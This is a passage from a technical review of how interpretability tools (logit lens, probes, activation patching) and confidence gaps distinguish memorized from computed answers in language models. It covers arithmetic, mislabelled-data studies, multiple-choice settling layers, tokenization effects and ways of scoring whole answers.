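When he replaced the activations at layer 20, the substituted answer was very unlikely to appear with any of the three sources. Its probability rose over layers 22 to 24 and had levelled off at its maximum by the last of these, when the logit lens readout had barely begun to change.

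The post's next experiment used a linear probe trained at each layer to predict the digit that Qwen would write. The layer 20 probe was right 50.8% of the time, and the correct digit was among its top three guesses 90% of the time. But the layer 5 probe was about as confident.

The Anthropic researcher doubted that Qwen had done any real calculation by layer 5. He suggested that attention had copied information about the question to the position the probe was reading before the feed-forward parts had used it. A probe trained on many products can then learn some of the arithmetic itself. It might learn, for example, that two numbers in the nineties have a product beginning with 8 or 9. The probe could then predict the digit from the activations before the model had worked it out.

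Researchers could test this explanation by training a control probe of the same kind to predict something Qwen doesn't need to calculate, such as the first digit of 7² + 24². If the control probe did equally well at layer 5, the probe itself would be doing the arithmetic.

| Instrument | Result for Qwen's products |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Right 50.8% of the time at layer 20, about as confident at layer 5 |
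| Activation patching | Substituted answer rare at layer 20, more likely over layers 22–24, at its maximum by layer 24 |
| Logit lens | Barely any change by layer 24 |

The three methods therefore give three different times for the same answer. Patching best shows when the answer takes effect. If substituting a state at layer 20 does not change the answer, later layers must still be drawing on the original question. Once the substitution does change the answer, at layer 24, the remaining layers no longer restore the original one.

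However, patching does not show when Qwen first computes the product, because the model could hold the result at another position and copy it across later. Mamidanna and colleagues' results make that unlikely for sums in Llama, but their study excluded Qwen because it splits numbers into digits.

These were informal forum experiments on one small model, so the exact layers are less certain than the disagreement between the logit lens and the probes. The Llama studies support the broader pattern, since the logit lens also lagged behind several of the probes in those studies.

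A claim that an answer settles "early" has to name the method used to detect it. LogitTrace uses the logit lens, which was the last of the three methods to detect Qwen's products. Yet He and colleagues, whose models included Qwen 2.5 7B, reported that a single digit dominated within the first ten layers on leaked problems. The results need not conflict, because He and colleagues compared the digits only with one another, while the forum author looked at the digit's share of all tokens.

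### What a memorized product would have to look like

None of these experiments included a product that the model had demonstrably memorized. Without that comparison, they cannot show whether layers 22–24 are late for a product to appear, or whether both memorized and computed products appear there in Qwen.

Even if Qwen had stored "7 × 24 = 168" as a single fact, it would still have to combine the 7, the multiplication sign and the 24 before looking up the result. In Llama, the numbers are combined about halfway through the model. A recalled product might therefore appear at almost the same layer as a computed one and end with an equally large gap. Recall could still be faster after that point, but in Qwen the change from almost no effect to full effect took only a few layers, so any difference would be small.

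A product stored as a phrase, like an idiom, could behave differently, because the early layers might recognize the whole string. Researchers could check this with Mamidanna and colleagues' method by preventing the numbers from interacting in the first 15 layers of Llama. They could then compare 7 × 24, the number of hours in a week, with 7 × 26, which has no such association. If Llama failed only on 7 × 24, that answer would depend on early recognition in a way that the answer to 7 × 26 did not.

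Partial results could also help distinguish computed answers from memorized ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the components that add 4 and 5 push the model to write 9, even in the expression (4 + 5) × 3, where other components keep it from giving 9 as the answer. A lens might therefore show 9 as the top prediction before 27. The model would not need the 9 if it recalled 27 directly. But the absence of a visible 9 would be weak evidence of recall, since a lens can miss information that the model is using.

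The most informative test would change one step of the calculation. The *Polymer* experiment did this for addition by replacing a digit lookup. For 7 × 24, researchers would have to find the component that supplies the last digit of 7 × 4, if the model has one, and replace it with the component for 7 × 3. The answer should change to a number ending in 1, perhaps 161, if the model computed 168, and stay the same if it memorized 168.

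This test could still mislead if the model both recalls and computes the product, because it could output 168 from memory even after the calculation changed. Training a model on incorrect sums avoids this problem because the recalled answer then differs from the computed one.

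## Memorized wrong answers to addition problems

If a model that has learned to add completes "3012 + 2473 =" with 7143 instead of 5485, and one line of its training data contains the same error, it must have memorized that answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models on such errors and examined how the models reproduced them.

### Training on deliberate errors

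In the first task, the model added two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The researchers used 40,000 problems for training and held out 10,000. They replaced the answers to 2%, 5% or 10% of the training problems (800, 2,000 or 4,000) with random numbers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the digit in the same place in the correct answer, so the model could not get any part of it by adding correctly.

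The second task was to combine two facts. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. The training data contained the single facts and 6,400 questions, and the researchers held out another 1,600. For 5% or 10% of the training questions (320 or 640), they replaced the correct answer with the name of a wrong person. Results were similar across noise rates, so they concentrated on 5%.

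Du and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of addition. The addition model had four layers and the relational model eight, both with 256 activations at each position. By the end of training, both models were almost perfect on the clean training items, the held-out items and the corrupted items, for which the wrong label counted as correct. A smaller addition model, with eight layers but only 128 activations at each position, could not memorize all the errors, and a smaller relational model, with four layers, got only 68% of held-out questions right at 10% noise.

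The researchers mostly scored the first token of each answer, which for a sum is the thousands digit. By step 4,000 of 12,000, the addition model gave the correct digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give the memorized wrong digits instead, so the researchers could compare how the model processed the same sum before and after it memorized the error.

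### The correct digit appears before the memorized one

Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the fully trained addition model at the equals sign. These are the approximate results for the corrupted sums, with the four layers numbered from 0 to 3:

| Layer | Correct digit ranks first | Memorized wrong digit ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 (last) | 0% | 100% |

About nine in ten memorized digits therefore had a prediction depth equal to the last layer. Even the 10% match rate at layer 2 is close to chance. If the lens got the digit wrong half the time and spread its errors evenly over the seven other possible digits, it would match the wrong label about 7% of the time.

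The 50% figure may mean that layer 2 holds only a partial result, since adding the two thousands digits and ignoring any carry from the hundreds gives the right first digit about half the time. Another test gives better evidence that the model can still do the whole addition. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit after the equals sign, the model completed the true sum almost perfectly. Given "3012 + 2473 = 5", for example, it would continue with "485", although its training data contained only the wrong answer, 7143, for that problem.

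For the relational task, the researchers used linear probes. At layer 5, a probe identified the correct person for just over 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% for guessing. At 5% noise, the probe's test set would have contained only 64 questions, but 30% is still about 19 correct answers, compared with about three from guessing. The order of events was less clear than in the addition task, because the memorized name was already becoming readable at layer 4.

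Du and colleagues also trained a larger model from scratch, using the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture, on sums with 5% noise. Under the logit lens, the correct digits again appeared first and the memorized errors replaced them in later layers.

### Recall that uses an intermediate result

Probes and lenses can't show whether the correct intermediate results contribute to recall, so the researchers removed one of those results. In the question about Adam, the model needs to identify Drew to reach the correct answer, Helen. It should not need to identify Drew to recall a wrong name it has memorized for the whole question.

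To remove Drew from a layer, the researchers trained a probe to identify the intermediate person and deleted the activation directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, then put the altered activations back into the model. The average probability of the memorized answers fell substantially, especially when they intervened at layer 2. It fell less than the probability of computed answers to held-out questions, so recall depended only partly on the intermediate person.

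This result makes a correct intermediate value weaker evidence that a model computed its answer. A model can form the correct intermediate result, use it, and still give a memorized answer. If a lens shows 9 before 27 on (4 + 5) × 3, for example, the 27 may still be memorized.

Switching off the attention heads that read the thousands digits removed much of the addition model's ability to compute the first digit of a sum, but impaired its recall of the memorized errors less. Switching off the heads that read the hundreds digits impaired recall by about the same amount, but only mildly affected computed answers. This fits the two tasks, since the thousands digits nearly determine the first digit of a sum, whereas recalling a particular error requires the model to distinguish that problem from thousands of similar ones.

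### Neurons that make an exception for one sum

Du and colleagues compared the final addition model with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it had memorized the wrong answers, to find where those answers override the computed digits. One error was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). The neuron that mattered most for this error normally responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, much like the range-detecting neurons that larger models use for ordinary arithmetic. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 in the early copy to 0.18 in the final model. Its response to other sums became noisier but kept largely the same broad pattern.

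The researchers call such changes "outlier heuristics". A neuron that should have supported 7564 barely activates for one pair of numbers, which helps make 6108 the model's answer instead.

They then took the feed-forward activations of one layer at a time from the early copy and inserted them into the final model. This sharply reduced recall of the errors but barely affected held-out sums. The lower layers mattered less, since even inserting activations from an unrelated problem there only mildly damaged both recalled and computed answers. The decisive changes were therefore in the feed-forward parts of the higher layers, although this experiment did not test whether the attention parts had also changed.

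These models first moved towards the computed digit, and the memorized one replaced it at the end. This contradicts the claim that recalled answers settle early, at least here. A detector that treated early settling as a sign of recall would misclassify most of these answers.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that a computed rule can survive far more errors. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, using wrong answers for up to 80% of the training sums. Networks that solve this task develop weights that repeat in regular waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron of a two-layer network and recovered almost perfect accuracy on unseen sums, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong.

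They also tried a version of this filter on a transformer, changing only its output step. Accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while the share of memorized errors that the model reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. The state just before the output step must therefore have contained more information about the correct sums than the model's answers showed. Unlike the networks in Du and colleagues' experiment, these networks began to fit the wrong labels slightly before the right ones. Liu and Lu attribute this partly to using the whole training set in every update.

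### Final confidence

The layer-by-layer percentages for the addition model are the share of sums in which a digit ranked first, not the digit's probability. Du and colleagues report no layer-by-layer probabilities and do not compare the final confidence of memorized errors with that of computed sums. They use answer probability only in the experiment that removed the intermediate person. Their study therefore tests the claim about early settling but not the claim that a large gap indicates recall.

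The gap was probably large in both groups. The addition model went through its training data about 600 times, and its loss function kept rewarding a higher probability for each label, whether the label was right or wrong.

Baldock and colleagues showed that the training procedure can strongly affect the logit gap in image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish horses from deer. With the usual loss function and training method, the average gap was 16, which makes the top answer about 9 million times as probable as the other. They then used a loss that stops rewarding confidence once an answer is correct, with very small updates calculated from all the images at once. The average gap fell to 0.0002, and the network separated the two classes only in its last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the networks differed in more than confidence. Still, it is hard to compare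 gaps between models that were trained differently.

### Mislabelled images

The idea that networks settle late on their answers to exceptions comes from older research on images, including Baldock and colleagues' 2021 study. When an image was mislabelled, its true class appeared in earlier layers than the memorized label, the same order as in the addition model. The true class also appeared first during training. This work is useful as history, but it concerns a different kind of model, so it cannot establish how language models recall answers.

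Baldock and colleagues also compared each image's prediction depth when it was in the training set with its depth when they held it out. Mislabelled images, and others that look like a different class, had a small depth when held out because the network quickly assigned them to the class they resembled. The same images had a large depth when the network had to fit the given label. The large depth therefore came from learning a label that conflicted with the image's appearance, not from the image being hard to classify.

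The layer where a memorized label first appears may not be the layer that stores it. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested this by resetting one part of an image classifier at a time and retraining that part only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The last layers were therefore not essential for storing the errors, even if the errors became visible there.

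Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that classifies images in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They also gave each image a random label and trained a small classifier at every layer to predict it, without letting this training affect the main network. The classifier at the first layer was right almost 0% of the time, and those at later layers were right much more often. Later layers evidently made it easier to single out individual images, which a network must do to memorize exceptions.

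### Wrong labels in text classification

Language models do not always store exceptions in their later layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels. To find which layers the memorized labels depended on, they replaced layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

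Replacing a single layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks described in most detail, making it forget all of them required changing seven to ten layers. Early layers generally mattered more than late ones. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped the examples from moving towards their wrong classes in every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few.

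This is the best evidence against a general rule that exceptions are recalled late. It does not show that the early layers contain the whole memory, because changing them also changes the input to every later layer. Dankers and Titov found that examples moved gradually from their true class to the wrong one, so an early intervention had less movement to undo.

The depth also varied with the task. The better a model generalized to new examples, the later the layer where the wrong label overtook the true one (rank correlation 0.75). Addition fits this pattern, since Du and colleagues' model was almost perfect on new sums and its errors appeared in the last layer. When a model reliably computes the right answer, that answer may be harder for a memorized one to override.

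### Common phrases and rare exceptions

A defender of early recall could reply that an idiom and a wrong sum are different kinds of memory. "Crying over spilt" has one familiar ending, and no rule favors another word. In "3536 + 4028 =", the memorized 6108 has to outweigh an answer the model can compute from the same tokens. The model also has to recognize the exact pair of numbers, because almost every similar pair follows the rule. Early recall of idioms and late recall of exceptions could therefore both occur.

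The difference may also be smaller than it seems. In the idiom experiments, the correct word rose in rank before it gained most of its probability. Du and colleagues recorded how often a digit ranked first, so they would have missed it if the memorized digit had already risen to second place at layer 2.

Leaked test questions are a third case. Their published answers are usually correct, so a model that has memorized an answer and can also compute it will usually get the same result both ways. It would then have no reason to switch answers late, so the absence of a late switch would not show that the model computed the answer. A late switch would not prove recall either, because a model that adds the thousands digits before adding the carry would also change its first digit late.

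Repetition complicates the comparison further, since a common idiom may occur in training far more often than any single error. *Memory Dial* (2026), which trains models with an adjustable pressure to memorize, found that the models memorized frequent sequences under weaker pressure than rare ones. That result is about how easily a model stores a sequence, but frequency might also affect how early the model recalls it.

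To separate conflict from repetition, researchers could train one model on two kinds of memorized line:

| Memorized line | Competing rule |
|---|---|
| 3536 + 4028 = 6108, among many correct sums | Addition, which gives 7564 |
| 3536 @ 4028 = 6108, where every answer after "@" is random | None |

Each kind would include lines that appear 10, 100 and 1,000 times, so that repetition varied independently of conflict. The researchers could then measure how far the memorized answer leads its strongest rival at each layer $\ell$:

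$$\Delta_\ell = \ln P_\ell(\text{memorized}) - \ln P_\ell(\text{rival})$$

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a similar measure to compare a country's memorized capital with a different one given in the prompt, and separately groups countries by how common their names are. For the wrong sums, the comparison would be with the first token of the true sum, and for the "@" lines, with the most probable other token. Because the logit lens can lag behind the model's processing, the researchers should also insert activations from before memorization, as Du and colleagues did, to find which layers recall depends on.

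If the "@" lines settled early and the wrong sums settled late no matter how often they were repeated, the conflict with a computed answer would explain the delay. If both kinds settled earlier with more repetitions, repetition would explain at least part of the difference between idioms and errors. If both settled late even after 1,000 repetitions, the lack of a competing rule would not be enough to produce early recall, and the idiom results would need another explanation, such as the familiar word patterns of ordinary language.

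## Common words, answer letters and answers split into several tokens

The layer at which an answer settles depends on conflict with a rule, repetition in training and the kind of token the model is about to write, such as a common word, an answer letter or the last digit of a number. Differences in token type can make recalled and computed answers look different, or alike, for reasons unrelated to memory.

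### Common words come first

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four open models continuing passages from English Wikipedia. They ranked each model's tokens by frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time at the last layer.

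According to the researchers, the first layers have not yet gathered much information from the rest of the passage, so a common word is the best available guess. Pythia's final prediction differed from its first-layer prediction about 80% of the time when the first-layer prediction was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost always when the first-layer prediction was outside the thousand most common.

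The lens itself might favour common words, because its training text contains so many of them. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained a new lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight. That word was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers, so the pattern probably comes from the model's activations.

If a model starts from common words, those words will often settle early. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" and "a" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The order was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a word reached the top rank instead of the first.

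An early "the" is therefore weak evidence of recall. Suppose a model's first layer predicts "the" after almost every passage. Whenever the final prediction is also "the", and no layer in between changes it, the prediction depth is 1. The depth is low because the model's default guess happened to fit, and the model has neither recalled that passage nor worked anything out.

This affects any comparison between whole passages. Prose contains many function words, while a list of names or chemical formulas contains few. The model's predictions would therefore settle earlier on average for the prose, even if neither text was in its training data.

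### Multiple-choice letters gather before the model chooses

Answer letters follow a different pattern. Gupta and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each preceded by four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, A, B, C and D rose to the top ranks together. The later layers determined which one ranked first. In Pythia 6.9B, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias toward A in the middle layers. On a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", "positive" led on average until the last layer.

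The researchers confirmed the two phases with activation patching, which does not depend on the lens. They took activations from the sentiment task and inserted them at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a later layer.

An answer letter can rank high halfway through the model only because it is one of the allowed answers. If A leads at layer 16, this may reflect the format and a preference for A. If the correct answers are evenly distributed across four letters, A will be correct for a quarter of the questions, and a researcher who looked only at those questions could mistake the preference for early recall.

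Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, measured when the choice itself occurs. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters against one another, then averaged the rank of the model's final choice over all questions.

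The *hard decision layer* is the layer at which this average improves most. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank at layer $\ell$, with 1 as the best rank, it is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\,(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell)$$

(The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would pick out the largest deterioration, but the text describes the largest improvement.)

These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

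| Model | Decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it onward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

By this definition every model must have a decision layer, because any curve that improves has a steepest point. The informative results are how steep the improvement is at that point and how little its layer varies across question sets. In Qwen, the average rank of the eventual answer on CommonsenseQA went from 2.42, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order, to 1.01 in a single layer. The change was much less complete in Llama on a harder set, MMLU-Pro, where the average went from 2.72 to 1.97. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the decision layer was the usual one for that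 model.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that memorization of the test sets is unlikely to explain this pattern. The decision layer was nearly the same for every question set, and four independently trained models all showed the sudden change. One of the sets, SuperGPQA, also came out after Llama and Mistral were trained. Mistral's decision layer was 20 on SuperGPQA, as it was on the other three sets. Llama's evidence is less clear because its decision layer moved from 18 to 23 on SuperGPQA, although its final accuracy there was only 32% and the position may be mostly noise.

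If answers to leaked and unleaked questions settle at the same layer, that layer can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of question. But the researchers did not identify any individual answers as memorized. With 100 questions per set, a few memorized answer letters could have settled early without visibly raising the accuracy of the early layers.

The multiple-choice format could also hide early recall. The researchers removed one option at random from every question with more than four, including all those in CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. This can change the letter of the correct answer, so a model that recalls the answer "whirlpool bath" must still find that text among the options and work out its letter. The phrase could be available much earlier than the letter, but the lens tracks only the letter.

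Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 separate training questions from each set generally raised their final accuracy but did not move the decision layer, except that Llama's layer on SuperGPQA returned to 18. Changing the answer labels had a more visible effect. With the labels A to D, Qwen's accuracy on one set was 70% from the decision layer onward and 72% at the end. With the Roman numerals i to iv, the figures for the same questions were 57% and 77%, so the answers settled more gradually. The researchers suggest that Roman numerals may be rarer as labels in training data.

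They also note that they counted only one form of each label. A middle layer might rank "b" or "second" above "B", and the lens would then place the decision at too late a layer. Gupta and colleagues saw this in Llama 3 8B, where a lower-case letter sometimes replaced one of the four capitals among the top predictions.

### Wrong answers settle only slightly later

Even if the settling layer barely changes between question sets, it could still vary with how sure the model is of each answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) tested this on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets, some both with and without a supporting text. Kim, Yoo and Oh treated wrong answers as a proxy for uncertainty and used the tuned lens to track the probability of each answer label. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to one across the labels, as with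 the digit features used to detect leaked problems.

The probability of the chosen label jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but after the jump it was consistently lower for wrong answers. The probability after the jump therefore distinguished right from wrong answers better than the timing of the jump did.

Kim and colleagues also calculated the correlation between prediction depth and giving a wrong answer. Their table lists 85 correlations, of which 81 are positive, so wrong answers tended to settle later. But 58 of them (68%) are below 0.3, and the highest is 0.48. A correlation of 0.3 means one quantity accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The paper's text gives the share below 0.3 as 80%, which does not match the table.

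The link between difficulty and depth is thus much weaker here than the first study of prediction depth might suggest, though that study used image classifiers and measured difficulty differently. The link may strengthen with ability, since in two of the five models the delay for wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did better.

Even a weak link between confidence margin and correctness could skew a comparison of leaked and new questions if the model gets more of the leaked ones right. Researchers can rule this out by comparing margins only on questions the model answered correctly.

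### The first token of a fact takes longest

The same recalled fact can settle both early and late if it takes several tokens to write. Gupta and colleagues asked models to complete statements such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City". They kept the cases in which the model gave the correct tokens and recorded the layer at which each one first ranked highest. In Pythia 6.9B, the averages for answers of three tokens were approximately as follows:

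| Token of the answer | Layer |
|---|---|
| First | 27 |
| Second | 20 |
| Third | 12 |

Single-token answers first ranked highest at around layer 15. The researchers suggest that the first token of a longer answer takes more processing because it commits the model to what follows. After "New York", "City" is an obvious continuation that a model might predict without using the question.

The three averages came from different sets of prompts, with 409 for the first token and 924 for the third. The third-token set therefore included facts that the model could finish but apparently not begin, which may explain some of the difference. However, the third token also appeared earlier than the first for wrong facts in all four models.

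Models probably recall most of these facts, since nobody can derive a statue's location from general rules. Recalled tokens therefore reached first rank at layers ranging from 12 to 27. Comparing the third token of a recalled name with the first digit of a computed product would make recall seem very early. Comparing the first tokens of both answers would remove much of the difference.

### One belief, several gaps

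Numbers can have the same problem, depending on the model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models among those that give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a single token for every number of up to three digits.

Suppose two models each give 168 a probability of 0.50, 158 a probability of 0.30 and 268 a probability of 0.20 as the answer to 7 times 24. The first model writes the answer as one token and the second writes it digit by digit.

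| What the model writes | Top choice | Runner-up | Probability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number | 168: 0.50 | 158: 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First digit | 1: 0.80 | 2: 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Second digit, after "1" | 6: 0.625 | 5: 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Third digit, after "16" | 8: 1.00 | none | 1.00 |

Both 168 and 158 start with 1, so the first digit is 1 with probability 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. After a 1, only those two numbers remain, so the next digit is 6 with probability 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. After "16", only 168 remains, so the last digit is 8 with probability 1.00. The product of the three top probabilities, 0.80 × 0.625 × 1.00, is 0.50, the probability of 168.

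With a threshold of 0.5, a researcher would call the first model unsure. They would call the second model confident at the first and third digits but unsure at the second. The average of the three digit gaps is 0.62, about three times the first model's gap.

The digit gaps can also change when the whole-number gap does not, because they depend on where the rival answers first differ from 168. If 268 had a probability of 0.30 and 158 had 0.20, the whole-number gap would still be 0.20, but the gap at the first digit would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and the gap at the second would rise from 0.25 to 0.43.

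Logit gaps have the same problem. The logit gap between 168 and 158 as single tokens is ln(0.50/0.30), or about 0.51. The second digit has the same gap, because the two numbers differ only there. The first digit has a gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39, and the third has no finite gap, because every alternative has zero probability.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens is a common way to compare answers of different lengths, but it makes the two models look different again. As a single token, 168 has a probability of 0.50. If the same total probability is split over three digits, the average is $0.50^{1/3}$, or about 0.79 per token. The LogitTrace paper's definition of memorization includes a minimum average of this kind. With a minimum of 0.7 per token, 168 could count as memorized in the model that writes digits but not in the one that writes whole numbers.

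A model can plausibly have high confidence in one digit of an answer and low confidence in another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, separate paths supply a sum's rough size and its last digit. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a similar division in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which write three-digit results as single tokens. They identified neurons that respond to the hundreds, tens or units of a sum, and replaced one group's activations with those from a different sum.

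In one example, the model was adding 347 and 231, which gives 578. Inserting the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 changed only the last digit, so the answer became 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, the same intervention on the hundreds neurons of Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the expected answer, which combines the other sum's hundreds digit with the original tens and units digits, from 0.23% to 45.79%. The main experiments used only sums without carries, in which the digits are independent.

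A single gap for the token "578" therefore combines several partly separate results. If the model gets the hundreds and tens right but the units wrong, it may give 573 a high probability and 578 a low one. Baeumel and colleagues also found digit-specific processing in Gemma 2, but that model writes one digit at a time, so the gap at each step concerns only the next digit.

Tokenization can also change whether the answer is right. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compared two ways of splitting the long numbers in addition problems for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models normally group digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Adding commas, as in 1,234,567, makes them group digits from the right, in line with thousands and millions. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%. If GPT-4 was calibrated on both versions, its average confidence must have risen too, although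 the sums were the same and no more likely to be in the training data.

### Some first digits are more common

A model that writes digit by digit may also favour some digits whatever the question is. In many collections of real-world numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. *Benford's law* gives the share of numbers that begin with digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

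Benford's law predicts that about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found digit frequencies close to this law in the public training data for OLMo 2.

They then tested six open models on seven kinds of maths problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. A model with no preference would write each digit about 10% of the time. Mistral 7B often wrote the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, and wrote 8 and 9 too rarely. When it made a mistake, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

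This preference can produce a gap that has little to do with the problem. As an extreme case, suppose the problem gives a model equal support for 1 and 9 as the first digit, and the model chooses between them using Benford's frequencies of 30.1% and 4.6%. It would give 1 a probability of 0.87 and 9 a probability of 0.13, a gap of 0.74. The measured preference is far weaker, but it should matter most when the model is unsure, and a first digit of 1 needs less support from the problem than a 9 does to reach the same probability.

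The model learned this preference from its training data, but the preference is not recall of a particular answer. Shao and colleagues used the logit lens on problems where the model was uncertain, and found that 1 gained most of its lead in the last few layers, while larger digits emerged earlier and more gradually. In cases where 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable at a middle layer, 1 then rose fastest. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite timing for word frequency, with common words leading in the first layers. The two studies used different lenses, and the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so the contrast may be partly an artefact. The layer at which a digit emerges can still depend on which digit it is, so comparing products that begin with 1 to products that begin with 8 would mix this effect with any effect of memory.

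### One answer in several spellings

Probability can also be divided among different ways to write the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" are all possible answers, and they share the available probability. When the listed options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability, but when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.".

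The wording of an answer can have a large effect on its probability. Given the words "The bar closed because", GPT-3 assigned a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" and about −20 to "it was 3:30AM". The two reasons are almost equally good, but the first was $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the task and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason. Both log-probabilities were about −12, so the earlier difference had come from the wording of the answers.

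Arithmetic answers can also have their probability split between different ways of writing the same number. Suppose a model gives "168" a probability of 0.45, "one hundred and sixty-eight" 0.40 and "158" 0.15. The gap between the two most probable strings is only 0.05, but both strings are the same answer. Their combined probability is 0.85, which is 0.70 higher than the probability of 158.

When an answer can be spelled in several ways, nearly identical outputs may be a sign of memorization, because a memorized line has one fixed wording. A prompt that asks for only digits rules out the other spellings, so nearly identical outputs are no longer evidence of memorization.

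Holtzman and colleagues' correction is to divide the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral text:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

A rare spelling such as "U.S. of A." has a small denominator, which reduces its disadvantage. Choosing the option with the highest score was often more reliable than choosing the one with the highest raw probability. However, the score is not a probability and can exceed 1, so the difference between the two highest scores is not a confidence margin.

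Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm competition can do. They add up the probabilities of all the listed options and call whatever is left over the remaining mass. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for every other string. Even if that 0.10 belonged entirely to other words for a puddle, the total for a puddle would be only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. Competition cannot change the choice if

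$$1 - \sum_i P(y_i) < P(y_1) - P(y_2)$$

where the sum runs over the listed options and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two most probable ones.

By the same reasoning, if the gap between the strings is 0.20 and the remaining probability is 0.10, the gap between the two meanings lies between 0.10 and 0.30, depending on where that remainder belongs. When the remaining probability is 0.60, the string gap is almost useless as an estimate of the gap between meanings.

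Listing the options in the prompt reduces the probability that a model gives to anything else. With lettered options and one solved example, the six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested gave nearly all their probability to the listed letters. This did not always make them more accurate, and the two models whose accuracy fell most, one of them the open model OPT 30B, had no instruction tuning. Changing the prompt can remove competition from other tokens but also change the model's answer, so researchers should use the same prompt for both groups of questions.

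### Scoring the whole answer

Most of these effects on the final gap have a straightforward remedy. The first step is to score whole answers by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$. For the digit-by-digit model, the formula gives 0.50 for 168, 0.30 for 158 and 0.20 for 268. The gap between the top two answers is 0.20, the same as for the model with single tokens.

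The product of the token probabilities should include the token that ends the answer. Without it, the string "16" would also have a probability of 0.50, because the model writes "16" every time it begins to write 168. Calculating the margin also requires the probability of the strongest rival, which may not share any tokens with the top answer. For a three-digit answer, researchers can score all 900 possible numbers.

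The second step is to add up the forms that mean the same thing. If $G$ is the set of acceptable spellings of one answer, then

$$P(G \mid x) = \sum_{y \in G} P(y \mid x)$$

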